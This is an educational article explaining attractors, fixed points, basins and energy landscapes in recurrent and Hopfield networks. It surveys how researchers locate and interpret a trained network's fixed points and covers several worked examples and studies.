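# Interpreting attractor-based computation: what phase-space and frequency analysis reveal about what a dynamical system computes

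## What does it mean for a network to compute with attractors?

A dynamical system is a state together with a rule that gives the next state from the current one. The state is a list of numbers, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum or the activity of every unit in a neural network. Many neural networks pass their input through a stack of layers once. Others repeatedly apply the same update rule to an internal state, so the answer depends on where the state goes. The state may come to rest, cycle through a loop, or never settle.

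Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers describe such networks using dynamical systems theory. Its central concept is the attractor, a set of states toward which the system tends. A network computes with attractors when its result depends on which attractor the state reaches, or on where the state lies on that attractor.

### States, trajectories and attractors

*Phase space* is the space of all possible states of a system, with one axis per variable. A pendulum has a two-dimensional phase space, and a network of 256 units has a 256-dimensional one. Each state is a point, and as the system runs, its state traces out a *trajectory*. Heidelberg University's *Predicting the Future*, an introduction for general readers, plots the trajectories of several pendulums with friction. They start from different positions, and all spiral in toward the same point, which represents the pendulum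 hanging still.

That point is a *fixed point*, a state that the update rule leaves unchanged. A rigid pendulum balanced exactly upright is at a fixed point too, but an unstable one, since the slightest push sends it away.

*Why a Dynamical Systems Perspective is Needed to Advance Time Series Modeling* (Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an *attractor* as a closed set of states that meets three conditions: a trajectory that starts in the set stays there, every trajectory from some open region around the set converges to it, and no smaller set has both properties. The largest region from which trajectories converge to the attractor is its *basin of attraction*. A system can have several attractors, each with its own basin, and the starting state determines which one the system reaches.

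A stable fixed point is the simplest attractor. A *limit cycle* is a closed loop of states that the system repeats and that pulls in nearby trajectories. A *line attractor* is a continuous line of stable or nearly stable fixed points. A push away from the line dies out, but a push along it persists because it moves the system to another fixed point.

The remaining kind is the chaotic attractor. Trajectories on it stay within a bounded region but never repeat, and two that start very close together separate exponentially fast. This separation limits how far ahead anyone can predict the exact state, even when the rule contains no randomness and the attractor's overall shape is well known.

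### One unit that stores one bit

A network with a single unit is enough to show most of this. Let its state be one number $x$ and let the update rule be

$$x(t+1) = \tanh(2x(t)).$$

The function tanh maps any number into the range between −1 and 1. A fixed point must satisfy $x = \tanh(2x)$, which has three solutions, 0 and approximately ±0.9575.

The slope of the map at each fixed point settles its stability. A small deviation from a fixed point grows or shrinks at the next step by a factor equal to the slope, which here is $2(1 - x^2)$. At zero the slope is 2, so deviations double and the point is unstable. At ±0.9575 it is about 0.166, so each step removes roughly five sixths of a small deviation. (With many units a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, takes the place of the slope.)

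Starting at 0.1 gives the sequence 0.197, 0.375, 0.636, 0.854, 0.936, 0.954, 0.957. Starting at −0.1 gives the same numbers with a minus sign. All positive states thus form one basin and all negative states the other, with the unstable point at zero as the boundary. Long after the start, the unit retains only the sign of its starting value, so it stores one bit.

Any weight larger than 1 would produce the same kind of behavior as the weight of 2. With any weight from −1 to 1, zero is the only fixed point and every trajectory decays to it. Such a change in the number or stability of attractors is called a *bifurcation*. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in Chaotic Time Series* (2019) uses the same one-unit map to explain that bifurcations disturb training because a small change in the weight can eliminate the state that training was steering toward.

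### What each kind of attractor is good for

To remember discrete items, a network needs several stable fixed points, one per item. Vecoven, Ernst and Drion (2020), in *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory*, built networks from units that can each have two stable states. Without input, a unit rests where $h = \tanh(ah)$. The network can change the feedback strength $a$, giving the unit one stable state when $a$ is below 1 and two when it is above 1. They tested whether networks could output the first number of a long random sequence after seeing the whole sequence. At 300 steps, the mean squared error was 0.0013 with their cell, 0.67 with the gated recurrent unit and about 1.0 with the LSTM (two standard recurrent designs). Always guessing zero would give an error of 1.0.

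The new cell differs from the standard ones in more than its feedback range, so this comparison alone does not show that bistability is the cause. Lambrechts, De Geeter and colleagues (2021) come closer in *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning*. They counted the attractors that a network could reach from its training data, and found that on long-memory tasks the error fell as the count rose. They also raised the count directly, in a preliminary round of training that did nothing else, and this improved later learning in several types of network. It sometimes reduced precision. They attribute precision to the rich motion before the state settles, which is plausible because settling erases everything except the sign in the one-unit example.

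A decision needs competing basins of attraction. Suppose the single unit starts at zero and receives an input of 0.1, added inside the tanh, for one step. The state moves to about 0.1 and then toward 0.9575. If an equal and opposite input arrives four steps later, the state is already near 0.63 and stays positive, so the earlier input determines the decision. Something similar seems to happen in the mouse brain. Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, review recordings from a premotor area of mice that had to remember which of two responses to make. During the delay before the response, activity moved toward one of two end states. When experimenters disturbed this activity, it either returned to its course or jumped to the other end state, and after a jump the mouse made the wrong response.

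Integration, the running sum of inputs, needs a line attractor. The simplest case is a unit without the tanh and with a weight of exactly 1, so that $x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t)$, where $u$ is the input. Every state is a fixed point when the input is zero. Inputs of 0.1 and −0.1 cancel, however far apart in time they arrive. The weight must be finely tuned. With a weight of 0.99, only 37% of a stored value is left after 100 steps, and with 1.01 the value grows to 2.7 times its size. Khona and Fiete describe a circuit in the brainstem that adds up eye-movement commands and holds the eyes in place afterwards, even in the dark. Drugs that weaken the circuit's internal feedback make its stored value decay.

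A limit cycle is the natural choice for timing and generating sequences, since the position on the loop indicates how much of the cycle has passed. Noise is a problem for both limit cycles and line attractors because the dynamics correct deviations away from the attractor but not along it. As a result, a remembered value slowly drifts and a clock slowly loses accuracy. For unbiased noise, Khona and Fiete give the spread in arrival time at the $T$-th state of a sequence as proportional to $\sqrt{T}$.

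The same review points out that a network can recall a stored pattern or clean up a noisy one in a few feedforward steps, without attractors. It describes recurrent attractor dynamics as indispensable only for integration and for persistent activity, including the short-term memory that depends on it.

### An input changes the attractors

So far the inputs have been brief or absent. A steady input changes the map. With a constant input $b$, the single unit's rule becomes $x(t+1) = \tanh(2x(t) + b)$. At $b = 0.3$, the stable states lie at about −0.91 and 0.98, and the boundary between their basins has moved from 0 to −0.31. Once $b$ exceeds about 0.53, the lower stable state and the boundary meet and vanish, and every initial state leads to the one remaining attractor.

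An input puts new information into the memory by pushing the state across the boundary. Suppose the unit is resting at −0.9575 and receives an input of 1. After two steps the state is at −0.42, and if the input stops there, the unit returns to −0.9575. After three steps the state is at 0.16, across the boundary, and if the input stops then, the unit goes on to 0.9575 and the stored bit is flipped.

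Strictly, then, a network has attractors only for a given input. In *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) treat the input as part of the map, so a different map acts at each step. Lambrechts and colleagues likewise define fixed points, basins and the number of stable states for one fixed input at a time.

In practice, researchers often choose tasks whose input stays constant for a while. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained a network to receive a direction, store it and later output it. They treated each phase of the task as a separate system with its own fixed points. While the stimulus is on, the state moves toward a fixed point that depends on the direction shown. After the stimulus goes off, the relevant fixed points form a ring,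 and the point the state reaches on the ring encodes the direction. The signal to respond rotates the ring so that the state's position on it, which had no effect through the output weights before, now affects the output. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* reports a similar procedure for a decision task, with a separate search for fixed points under each of 50 input combinations.

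Inputs such as speech and text keep changing. For inputs like these, Ashwin and Ceni (2023), in *Transitions in echo index and dependence on input repetitions*, count how many different stable long-run responses a network has to the same input sequence. With weak inputs, the count equals the number of attractors the network has without input. With strong inputs, it drops to one, so the starting state no longer matters. At intermediate strengths, it depends on the details of the sequence, including how many times in a row each input repeats. In the single unit, for example, two steps of input leave the stored bit unchanged, but three overwrite it.

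### Which networks run this way

A *recurrent neural network* (RNN) takes inputs one at a time. It computes each new state from the previous state and the current input, and a second function, the *readout*, turns the state into an output. All the trained networks in the examples above are RNNs.

In a *Hopfield network*, the input is the starting state. A learning rule strengthens the connections between units that are active together in a pattern, which turns each stored pattern into a stable fixed point. If the network starts from a damaged version of a pattern, it moves to the complete one, provided it does not store too many patterns. Because the connections are symmetric, a quantity called the energy never rises as the network runs.

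*Coupled-oscillator networks* compute with oscillating units. The coupling pulls the phases of connected units together or pushes them apart until they lock into a pattern. Each oscillator then keeps cycling while the phase differences stay constant, so the same behavior is a limit cycle in the oscillators' own variables and a fixed point in the phase differences. *Computing with Coupled Oscillator Networks* (2026) stresses that a description in phases alone fits many kinds of physical hardware. For example, the phases of an electronic circuit in *Autonomous Learning of Attractors for Neuromorphic Computing with Wien Bridge Oscillator Networks* (2025) closely followed the Kuramoto model, the standard equation for coupled oscillators.

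A *deep equilibrium model* outputs a fixed point. *Deep Equilibrium Models* (2019) replaced the stack of layers with a single map $f(z, x)$, where $x$ is the input and $z$ is the state, and used a root-finding algorithm to solve $z = f(z, x)$. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) explains that applying the map repeatedly also finds the fixed point when the map is contractive, meaning that it brings any two states closer together. A contractive map has exactly one fixed point for each input. The model computes by using the input to set the location of this single attractor, whereas a Hopfield network settles into one of several.

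*Looped language models* apply the same block of transformer layers, the building blocks of current language models, several times before they predict the next word. A model that runs two layers eight times performs sixteen layers of computation but stores the weights of only two. Some designs also put ordinary layers before and after the loop. According to *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026), several groups have released looped models with 1 to 3.5 billion parameters. Some, such as Huginn, feed the original input into every pass along with the current state, while others, such as Ouro, use the input only to set the starting state.

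The architecture doesn't guarantee that these models settle. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four of them for 128 loops. Huginn and two others approached fixed points, while Ouro kept drifting. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about whether a looped model should have fixed points. Some train for them and loop many times, while others do without them and use few loops.

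### Three meanings of "what does it compute?"

Someone who asks what a network computes may want to know which outputs follow which inputs, what steps lead from input to output (the algorithm), or which fixed points, cycles and basins in the network's state space carry out those steps (the mechanism).

The distinction has a long history in the study of the brain. In *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, Marr and Poggio argued that the computation, the algorithm, the mechanism and the hardware are four nearly independent levels of description. Later authors mostly work with three. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes them as the system's function, the series of computations that achieves it, and the neural substrate of that algorithm. The top level in these schemes concerns the system's purpose, which a record of inputs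 and outputs alone cannot establish. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) observes that neural networks also blur the line between the lower two levels, algorithm and implementation.

We can answer all three questions for the single unit. If the readout is the sign of the state, the output is the sign set by the last input strong and long enough to switch the state. The algorithm stores a bit until such an input overwrites it. The mechanism is a pair of stable fixed points with an unstable one between them.

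Reversing the sign of the weight gives $x(t+1) = -\tanh(2x(t))$. This replaces the two stable fixed points with a single attractor, a cycle on which the state alternates between 0.9575 and −0.9575. The bit is now stored in whether the state is positive on even or odd steps. If the inputs and the readout also change sign on every other step, this network gives exactly the same outputs as the original and keeps and overwrites its bit in the same way, even though its attractors are different.

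## How are a trained network's fixed points found, and what have they explained?

A one-unit network's fixed points are the solutions of one short equation. A trained network can have a thousand units, and nobody chose where its fixed points lie, because training adjusts the weights only to produce the right outputs. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) proposed a numerical search for fixed points, which many later studies of recurrent networks have adopted.

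Simulation finds only some of a trained network's fixed points. Running the network forward leads to the stable ones, and running it backward leads to those that are unstable in every direction. Neither finds *saddles*, which are stable in some directions and unstable in others. Saddles matter because they sit on the boundaries between basins. A saddle with a single unstable direction draws in trajectories from a large region and then sends them to one attractor or another, depending on which side they leave from.

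### The search

The search begins by holding the input constant, often at zero, so that the same map $F$ acts at every step. It then assigns each state $h$ the number

$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|F(h) - h|^2,$$

which is half the squared distance that the state moves in one step. This number is zero at every fixed point, stable or not, and positive everywhere else. (Sussillo and Barak worked in continuous time, where $q$ is half the squared speed, the formula for the kinetic energy of a unit mass.)

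An optimiser then starts from some state and adjusts it to lower $q$, until no small change lowers it further. The optimiser doesn't follow the network's own dynamics, so it can converge to a saddle that the network would move away from. Since $q$ can have many minima, researchers repeat the search from hundreds or thousands of starting states, usually ones that the network visited while doing its task. Runs that end at the same state count as one point.

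Some runs end at true fixed points, where $q$ is zero to within numerical precision. Others stop at a minimum where $q$ is small but positive. Sussillo and Barak call this a *ghost*, because it often marks where a fixed point would exist if a parameter were slightly different. The single unit $x(t+1) = \tanh(2x(t) + b)$ has a ghost just after its lower stable state disappears. At $b = 0.55$ that region has no fixed point, but near $x = -0.716$ the state moves by less than 0.009 per step. Starting from −0.9575, the unit takes 26 steps to become positive, compared with three when $b = 1$.

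That ghost would work as a memory for a task that lasts ten steps. The method therefore keeps *slow points*, meaning any states where $q$ falls below a chosen cut-off, whether or not they are minima. Few tasks need a memory that lasts forever, and in a noisy network a very slow point may be indistinguishable from a fixed one.

### Reading the motion around a fixed point

The next step is to compute the Jacobian $J$ at each point found. If the state deviates from a fixed point by a small vector $\delta$, the deviation one step later is approximately $J\delta$. Along an eigenvector of $J$, the eigenvalue $\lambda$ plays the part of the single unit's slope, so the number of eigenvalues above 1 in size gives the number of unstable directions. A complex pair of eigenvalues means that the deviation rotates, and the angle of the pair gives the rotation per step. The size of an eigenvalue also gives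 a time constant,

$$\tau = \left|\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}\right|,$$

the number of steps in which a deviation falls to about 37% of its size. For $\lambda = 0.5$ this is 1.4 steps, and for $\lambda = 0.999$ it is about 1,000.

*Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) justifies linearizing around a fixed point with the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which guarantees that the motion near the point is qualitatively the same as that of the linear approximation, provided that no eigenvalue has magnitude exactly 1. A perfect line attractor violates this condition because its eigenvalue along the line is 1. At a slow point, the approximation also includes a constant drift. Sussillo and Barak's criterion for such cases is that the linear term must be larger than both the drift and the quadratic term that the approximation drops.

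Eigenvalues describe what happens in the long run, and the first few steps can look very different. Take the Jacobian

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.5, but a deviation can still grow before it shrinks. The deviation $(0, 1)$ becomes $(10, 0.5)$, then $(10, 0.25)$, then $(7.5, 0.125)$, and takes eight steps to shrink below its original size. It grows at first because the 10 makes a little activity in the second unit strongly drive the first.

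A matrix is *non-normal* when it lacks a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, and $J$ is an extreme case with only one eigenvector direction. The largest singular value of $J$, just over 10, is the greatest factor by which a perturbation can grow in one step. In a nonlinear network, such growth can carry the state out of the region where the linear approximation holds, or even into another basin, although every eigenvalue indicates stability.

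### Memories, rhythms and a running average

Sussillo and Barak's main example extends the one-bit memory to three bits. The network has three inputs, which are zero except for occasional pulses of +1 or −1, and three outputs. Each output must hold the sign of the last pulse on its own input and ignore the other two inputs, so the network must store $2^3 = 8$ memories. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units on this task, then searched for fixed points starting from 600 states the network had visited.

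Sussillo and Barak found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each memory. Another 16 were saddles with one unstable direction, and trajectories started beside these saddles ran to the memories on either side. To test whether the network uses the saddles, they took one transition and gradually raised the size of the input pulse from 0 to 1. The trajectories passed closer and closer to a saddle before crossing to the other memory. The remaining two points had four unstable directions each and no obvious use. The layout of the saddles was also inefficient, with more than one between some pairs of memories.

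Another network, with 200 units, had to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies. A constant input specified the frequency, so the search for fixed points had to run separately for each input value. In the middle of each oscillation, the search found a fixed point with two unstable directions, along which the state spirals outward. The rotation rate calculated from the eigenvalues closely matched the output frequency, even though the oscillation runs far from the fixed point. Because this match was not guaranteed, Sussillo and Barak computed the terms of the approximation along all 51 trajectories and found that the linear term was at least twice the size of the quadratic one.

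Their third network, with 100 units, received pulses of varying size and had to output the average of the last two. This requires storing two graded values, and an ideal solution would be a plane of fixed points. The trained network had only two true fixed points, but it also had a sheet of slow points, where its state changed little over the roughly 30 seconds of a trial. A search restricted to exact fixed points would have missed almost all of this memory structure. Random changes to the weights degraded the sheet and made the state move faster along it, but the sheet stayed in approximately the same place and the network still worked, with a mean squared error below 0.01.

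### A line that carries the sentiment of a review

These tasks were built to be simple, but *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to networks that read reviews word by word and classify them as positive or negative. The paper covers four types of recurrent network trained on three datasets, and describes an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews in the most detail.

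With the input at zero, they found about 500 approximate fixed points for each type of network, and the points lay along a curve. The slowest direction at these points had a time constant of around 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of around 100. An average Yelp review has about 175 words, so only a few directions can retain information from its beginning.

A slow line could exist without having anything to do with the answer, so the case rests on how words and outputs relate to it. In the linear approximation, a word $x$ that the network read $k$ steps ago contributes

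$$\sum_a \lambda_a^k\, r_a\, \ell_a^\top J^{\text{inp}} x$$

to the current state, where $J^{\text{inp}}$ is the matrix of derivatives with respect to the input. The left eigenvector $\ell_a$ determines how strongly the word excites mode $a$, the right eigenvector $r_a$ is the direction in which that mode moves the state, and $\lambda_a^k$ is the fraction that remains. (The left and right eigenvectors differ because the Jacobian is non-normal.)

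For the slowest mode, positive and negative words gave large values of opposite sign, and neutral words gave values near zero. The mode's right eigenvector pointed along the line of fixed points, which was aligned with the readout weights. Since the readout is linear, moving along the line changes the prediction. So the network mostly keeps a running count of positive against negative words, stored as its position on the line.

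Over a single step, the linear approximation at the nearest fixed point was off by about 10%. Over a whole document, these errors accumulated, and the linearised network classified far worse than the original. The 2021 paper's method, Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems, addresses part of this problem by training a second network alongside the RNN to supply a suitable point for the linear approximation at each state.

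A running count also ignores word order. A classifier that uses only word counts reached 93.4% on Yelp, against 95.1% for the LSTM, so the LSTM gained almost two percentage points from something beyond counting. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that it was handling negations such as "not bad", but they had not found the mechanism. On the IMDB film reviews, however, the word-count classifier beat all four recurrent networks. The paper's results were similar across nearly all combinations of network and dataset, apart from one standard RNN that showed an unstable oscillation.

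### Fewer attractors than answers

With more than two classes, it would be natural to expect one attractor per class. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, trained small recurrent networks to sort requests to a voice assistant into seven intents, such as playing music or asking about the weather. They ran the search from more than 25,000 states. Of the four networks for which they list fixed points, none had seven attractors:

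| Network | Units | Attractors | Saddles with one unstable direction | Other saddles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RNN | 10 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Standard RNN | 16 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| GRU | 10 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| GRU | 16 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The networks still separated all seven intents. Their states at the end of a sentence formed seven distinct clusters, and the center of each cluster pointed in nearly the same direction as the readout weights for that intent (an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect alignment). The prediction depends only on the state after the last word, and the state need not have settled by then. One GRU had only three attractors, so at least four of the seven intents had no attractor of their own.

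This makes the clusters more informative than the fixed points for this task. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues used the clusters to study errors on a second dataset, of airline enquiries, in which 74% of the examples belong to one intent. The network was right 93.7% of the time but never correctly identified requests about meals, for which it had seen six training examples. They checked separately whether the states for an intent form a distinct cluster and whether the readout weights point toward that cluster, since a failure of either kind produces the same wrong answers.

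### Random switching with a single fixed point

In these tasks, the input sentences drive the network's state. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, studied networks that must switch at random by themselves. A hidden Markov model jumps randomly between a few hidden states and emits a symbol at every step, with probabilities that depend on its current hidden state. The team trained recurrent networks to produce symbol sequences with the same statistics as those from hidden Markov models. The networks they analysed had 150 units and received only random noise as input.

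Without noise, the trained network reached the same single fixed point from every starting state. With noise, its state moved around closed orbits, which got larger as the noise became stronger. It lingered in slow regions, each associated with a different output, and crossed quickly between them. This differs from the more obvious design, which would use one stable fixed point per hidden state and let noise move the network between their basins.

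Torre and colleagues point out that linearising at the one fixed point explains little of this. They instead ran many short simulations from states along the orbits and counted the steps before the most likely output changed. In the slow regions, the change took more than eight steps on average. Next to these regions lay "kick-zones", where it took two to eight steps and a few directions were unstable. Once the state left a kick-zone, it moved on to the next slow region almost regardless of the noise.

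In a network trained on a two-state model, they traced the switch to six units, three for each direction of travel. These units are inactive in the slow regions and close to their threshold in the kick-zones. Two larger groups, about 70 units in total, accumulate the noise and push the six units over their threshold. Silencing the relevant units trapped the state in its slow region, and doubling their activity made it overshoot the next one. Interfering with units outside the noise-accumulating groups left the switching intact. These interventions are stronger evidence about the mechanism than a list of fixed points, and the search for fixed points would not have suggested them.

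### From a list of points to a graph

Even when a network does use separate attractors, a list of them doesn't show how hard it is to get from one to another. In *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors*, Ceni, Ashwin and Livi (2019) describe a network as a directed graph whose nodes are stable fixed points. An edge from one point to another means that a push of limited size can move the state from the first point into the second's basin. The size of the smallest such push is the edge's *excitability threshold*.

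They illustrate the idea with a two-bit memory built from two units. If the units do not influence each other, each follows $x(t+1) = \tanh(3x(t) + 6u(t))$, where $u$ is its input. The four stable fixed points lie near the corners of a square, at $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$. Flipping one bit requires a push of about 1, and flipping both at once about $\sqrt{2}$. A graph whose largest allowed push is between these two sizes contains exactly the transitions the task needs.

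Coupling the two units with positive weights shrinks the basins of the two memories whose bits differ. These memories become easier to leave and harder to reach, and they vanish at a coupling of about 0.47. All four memories are stable below that value, but the graph still shows which ones are fragile.

In a large network, the shortest way out of a basin may lie in a direction that no input can push the state. Ceni and colleagues therefore define a second threshold, never smaller than the first, that counts only states reachable through the task's inputs. They also give an algorithm that finds the fixed points and the graph's edges from a trained network and one of its trajectories. On a trained two-bit memory, the graph helped to explain the network's errors and to estimate how much noise it could tolerate. They also found that the network occasionally used extra dimensions to switch between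 memories. Those dimensions add little to the variance, so the usual plots of only the few directions with the most variance can hide the switching.

### Solving for fixed points region by region

For some networks no optimiser is necessary. A ReLU unit outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one through unchanged. Once it is settled which ReLU units are on and which are off, the whole update is linear:

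$$z(t+1) = A_\sigma z(t) + c,$$

where $\sigma$ is the on–off pattern. Each pattern corresponds to a region of phase space and offers one candidate fixed point, $z^* = (I - A_\sigma)^{-1}c$, as long as the inverse exists. The candidate is real only if it lies inside its own region.

The one-variable system $z(t+1) = 0.5z(t) + \text{ReLU}(z(t)) - 1$ shows how this works. For negative $z$, the candidate is −2, which lies in its region and is therefore a real fixed point. It is stable because the slope there is 0.5. For positive $z$, the candidate is 2, which is also real but unstable because the slope is 1.5. If the constant is +1 instead of −1, the negative region gives 2 and the positive region gives −2. Both candidates fall outside their regions, so the system has no fixed point.

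Searching every region for fixed points is difficult because $P$ ReLU units can create up to $2^P$ regions, or more than $10^{38}$ for 128 units. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) avoids this problem for networks whose weight matrix has low rank. At rank 2, all fixed points must lie on one plane. The boundaries from 128 units divide that plane into at most 8,257 pieces, so an exact search can check them all. The paper also tests a faster approximate method that jumps from each false candidate fixed point to the region where that candidate lies. On a rank-2 network with 128 units and 17 fixed points, this method did not find all 17.

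*Almost-linear* RNNs have fewer regions because only a few of their units are ReLUs and the rest are linear. Such small models are easy to analyse but often fail to train. Tamura and Tanaka (2026), in *From Redundancy to Minimality*, train a larger one and then simplify it. They record which regions the trajectories visit and replace the ReLUs with linear units one at a time. Each replacement removes a boundary and merges the regions on either side. They reject any merger of two regions that each contain a fixed point, then train the reduced network further to check that it can still reproduce the original dynamics.

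The same rule shows when to stop, because under mild conditions a region can contain only one fixed point. A system with $Q$ fixed points therefore needs at least $Q$ regions and at least $\log_2 Q$ ReLUs, rounded up. For a chaotic electronic circuit with five fixed points, the minimum is five regions and three ReLUs. Tamura and Tanaka report that their procedure found minimal models much more often than direct training did, on several chaotic systems and on two- and three-bit memories. The bound accounts only for fixed points, and a system may need more regions to guide the motion between them.

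### What the results depend on

For ordinary networks, which fixed points turn up depends on where the search starts and on what it accepts. Researchers choose both very differently. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) used six starting states for each of two rhythms, namely one average state and five slightly perturbed copies. *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts* (2023), which fits models to recordings of neural activity, used 1,024 and accepted much faster points:

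| Study | Starting states | Cut-off for $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sussillo and Barak, three-bit memory | 600 | about $10^{-30}$ |
| *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* | 6 per rhythm | $10^{-10}$ |
| Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues | over 25,000 | $10^{-8}$ |
| *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts* | 1,024 | $7 \times 10^{-3}$ |

The cut-offs are not strictly comparable, because the studies define $q$ slightly differently and their models run on different time scales. *JEDI* (2026), another method for modeling neural recordings, itself used two different cut-offs, $10^{-15}$ for a simulated memory task and $10^{-9}$ for recordings from motor cortex.

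At $b = 0.55$, the ghost in the single unit has a $q$ of about $4 \times 10^{-5}$, so a cut-off of $10^{-4}$ would list it as a fixed point and a cut-off of $10^{-8}$ would not. Even a point that passes the stricter test can still drift by 0.00014 per step. Maheswaranathan and colleagues tried several cut-offs and got similar results, a check that takes little effort. Searching from more starting states also helps, but it cannot prove that no fixed point was missed. Whether any search can be complete is a harder question.

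The search also misses cycles, because no state on a cycle is a fixed point. For the single unit with the reversed weight, it finds only the unstable fixed point at zero and not the two-state cycle. Applying the map twice per step turns both states of the cycle into fixed points, which the same search can find. This approach needs a separate search for each possible period, and it fails for orbits that never exactly repeat. In Sussillo and Barak's sine-wave network, the search located the centers of the oscillations, while the oscillations were known from simulation.

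Finally, each search describes the network under one constant input. That suits the sine-wave network, whose input is constant, but a network that reads text never receives zero input in the middle of a sentence. Maheswaranathan and colleagues partly justified using zero input by repeating the linearisation around the average word. The results did not change, because the average word vector was almost zero. Individual words are further from zero, and the linear approximation treats each one as a small perturbation that leaves the fixed points in place. The analysis would therefore miss the effect of a word that creates or removes a fixed point while it is present.

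## When does a network have an energy landscape, and what does it show?

Some networks, including Hopfield networks, have an energy function, which gives each state an energy that never rises as the network runs. Plotting this energy as height over phase space produces a landscape where the state can only move downhill or stay where it is, and the stable fixed points lie at the bottoms of valleys. The landscape shows what lies between the fixed points, while a list of them gives only the places where the network can stop. An energy function is also called a Lyapunov function, and control engineers use it to prove that a system stays within safe limits.

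### Why the energy never rises

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, gave the formula for his network's energy. Each of the network's $N$ units has a value $s_i$ of 1 or −1 (Hopfield used 1 and 0), and $W_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection from unit $j$ to unit $i$. At each step one unit, chosen at random, adds up its input $h_i = \sum_j W_{ij}s_j$ and takes the sign of the result. If the input is zero, the unit keeps its value. The energy is

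$$E = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}s_i s_j = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,s^\top W s.$$

Suppose that unit $i$ changes by $\Delta s_i$. If no unit connects to itself, $s_i$ appears in the sum only alongside other units, once with the weight $W_{ij}$ and once with $W_{ji}$. The energy therefore changes by

$$\Delta E = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta s_i \sum_j (W_{ij} + W_{ji})\,s_j.$$

When the weights are symmetric ($W_{ij} = W_{ji}$), this becomes $\Delta E = -\Delta s_i h_i$. A unit changes only to match the sign of its input, so $\Delta s_i$ and $h_i$ have the same sign and each change lowers the energy by $2|h_i|$. The network therefore can't return to an earlier state, and since it has a finite number of states, it must eventually stop changing.

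The proof needs symmetry to replace $\tfrac{1}{2}(W_{ij} + W_{ji})$ with $W_{ij}$. A unit's update depends only on its incoming weights, but the energy also depends on its outgoing weights. Without symmetry, the incoming weights' contribution still lowers the energy, but the outgoing weights' contribution can raise it by more.

The other two conditions also matter. The single unit with the reversed weight has a trivially symmetric weight matrix but still alternates forever, because its one weight is a negative self-connection. Two units joined by weights of 1 and started at (1, −1) swap values at every step if they update simultaneously, but settle at (1, 1) or (−1, −1) if they update one at a time.

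Hopfield (1984), in *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties*, extended the approach to units with continuous values. For the original single unit with a constant input, $x(t+1) = \tanh(2x(t) + b)$, one energy function is

$$E(x) = x\,\text{artanh}(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 - x^2) - x^2 - bx.$$

With no input, the landscape has two valleys, at $x = \pm 0.9575$, and a ridge at zero that is 0.33 higher. The input adds the term $-bx$, which tilts the landscape. At $b = 0.3$, the ridge is 0.09 above the valley at negative $x$, and at about $b = 0.53$ that valley disappears, which is the bifurcation described earlier.

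### One stored pattern in four units

To store a pattern $\xi$, set $W = \xi\xi^\top - I$. This puts a weight of 1 between units that have the same value in the pattern and −1 between units that differ. For $\xi = (1, 1, -1, -1)$ the energy depends only on how many units match the pattern:

| Units that match the pattern | Number of states | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (the pattern) | 1 | −6 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 |
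| 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 (the reversed pattern) | 1 | −6 |

Flipping the first unit gives (−1, 1, −1, −1) and raises the energy from −6 to 0. The first unit now has an input of 3, so its next update restores the pattern. The other three units already have the same signs as their inputs, so updating them changes nothing.

The six states with two wrong units form the ridge. In these states, every unit's input has the opposite sign to its value, so whichever unit updates first will flip. That flip determines which valley the state enters, so the same starting state can lead to either memory.

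The reversed pattern, (−1, −1, 1, 1), is also a minimum, even though it was not stored. The energy contains only products of two units, so flipping the sign of every unit leaves it unchanged.

### How many patterns fit

Hopfield stored several patterns by adding their matrices. In a network of 100 units with 14 random patterns, a unit in a stored pattern receives an input of 99 toward its correct value. The other 13 patterns add interference, which has a typical size of 36. The interference outweighs the correct input for roughly 0.3% of units. Each wrong unit then weakens the correct input to the others, so errors can spread.

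In Hopfield's simulations with 100 units, five patterns were almost always stable. With 15 patterns, about half the memories ended with fewer than five wrong units, and the rest moved to quite different states. He estimated the limit at about $0.15N$ patterns for a network of $N$ units. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky later calculated a limit of about $0.138N$ for random patterns in very large networks. Adding patterns beyond the limit makes the old memories irretrievable too.

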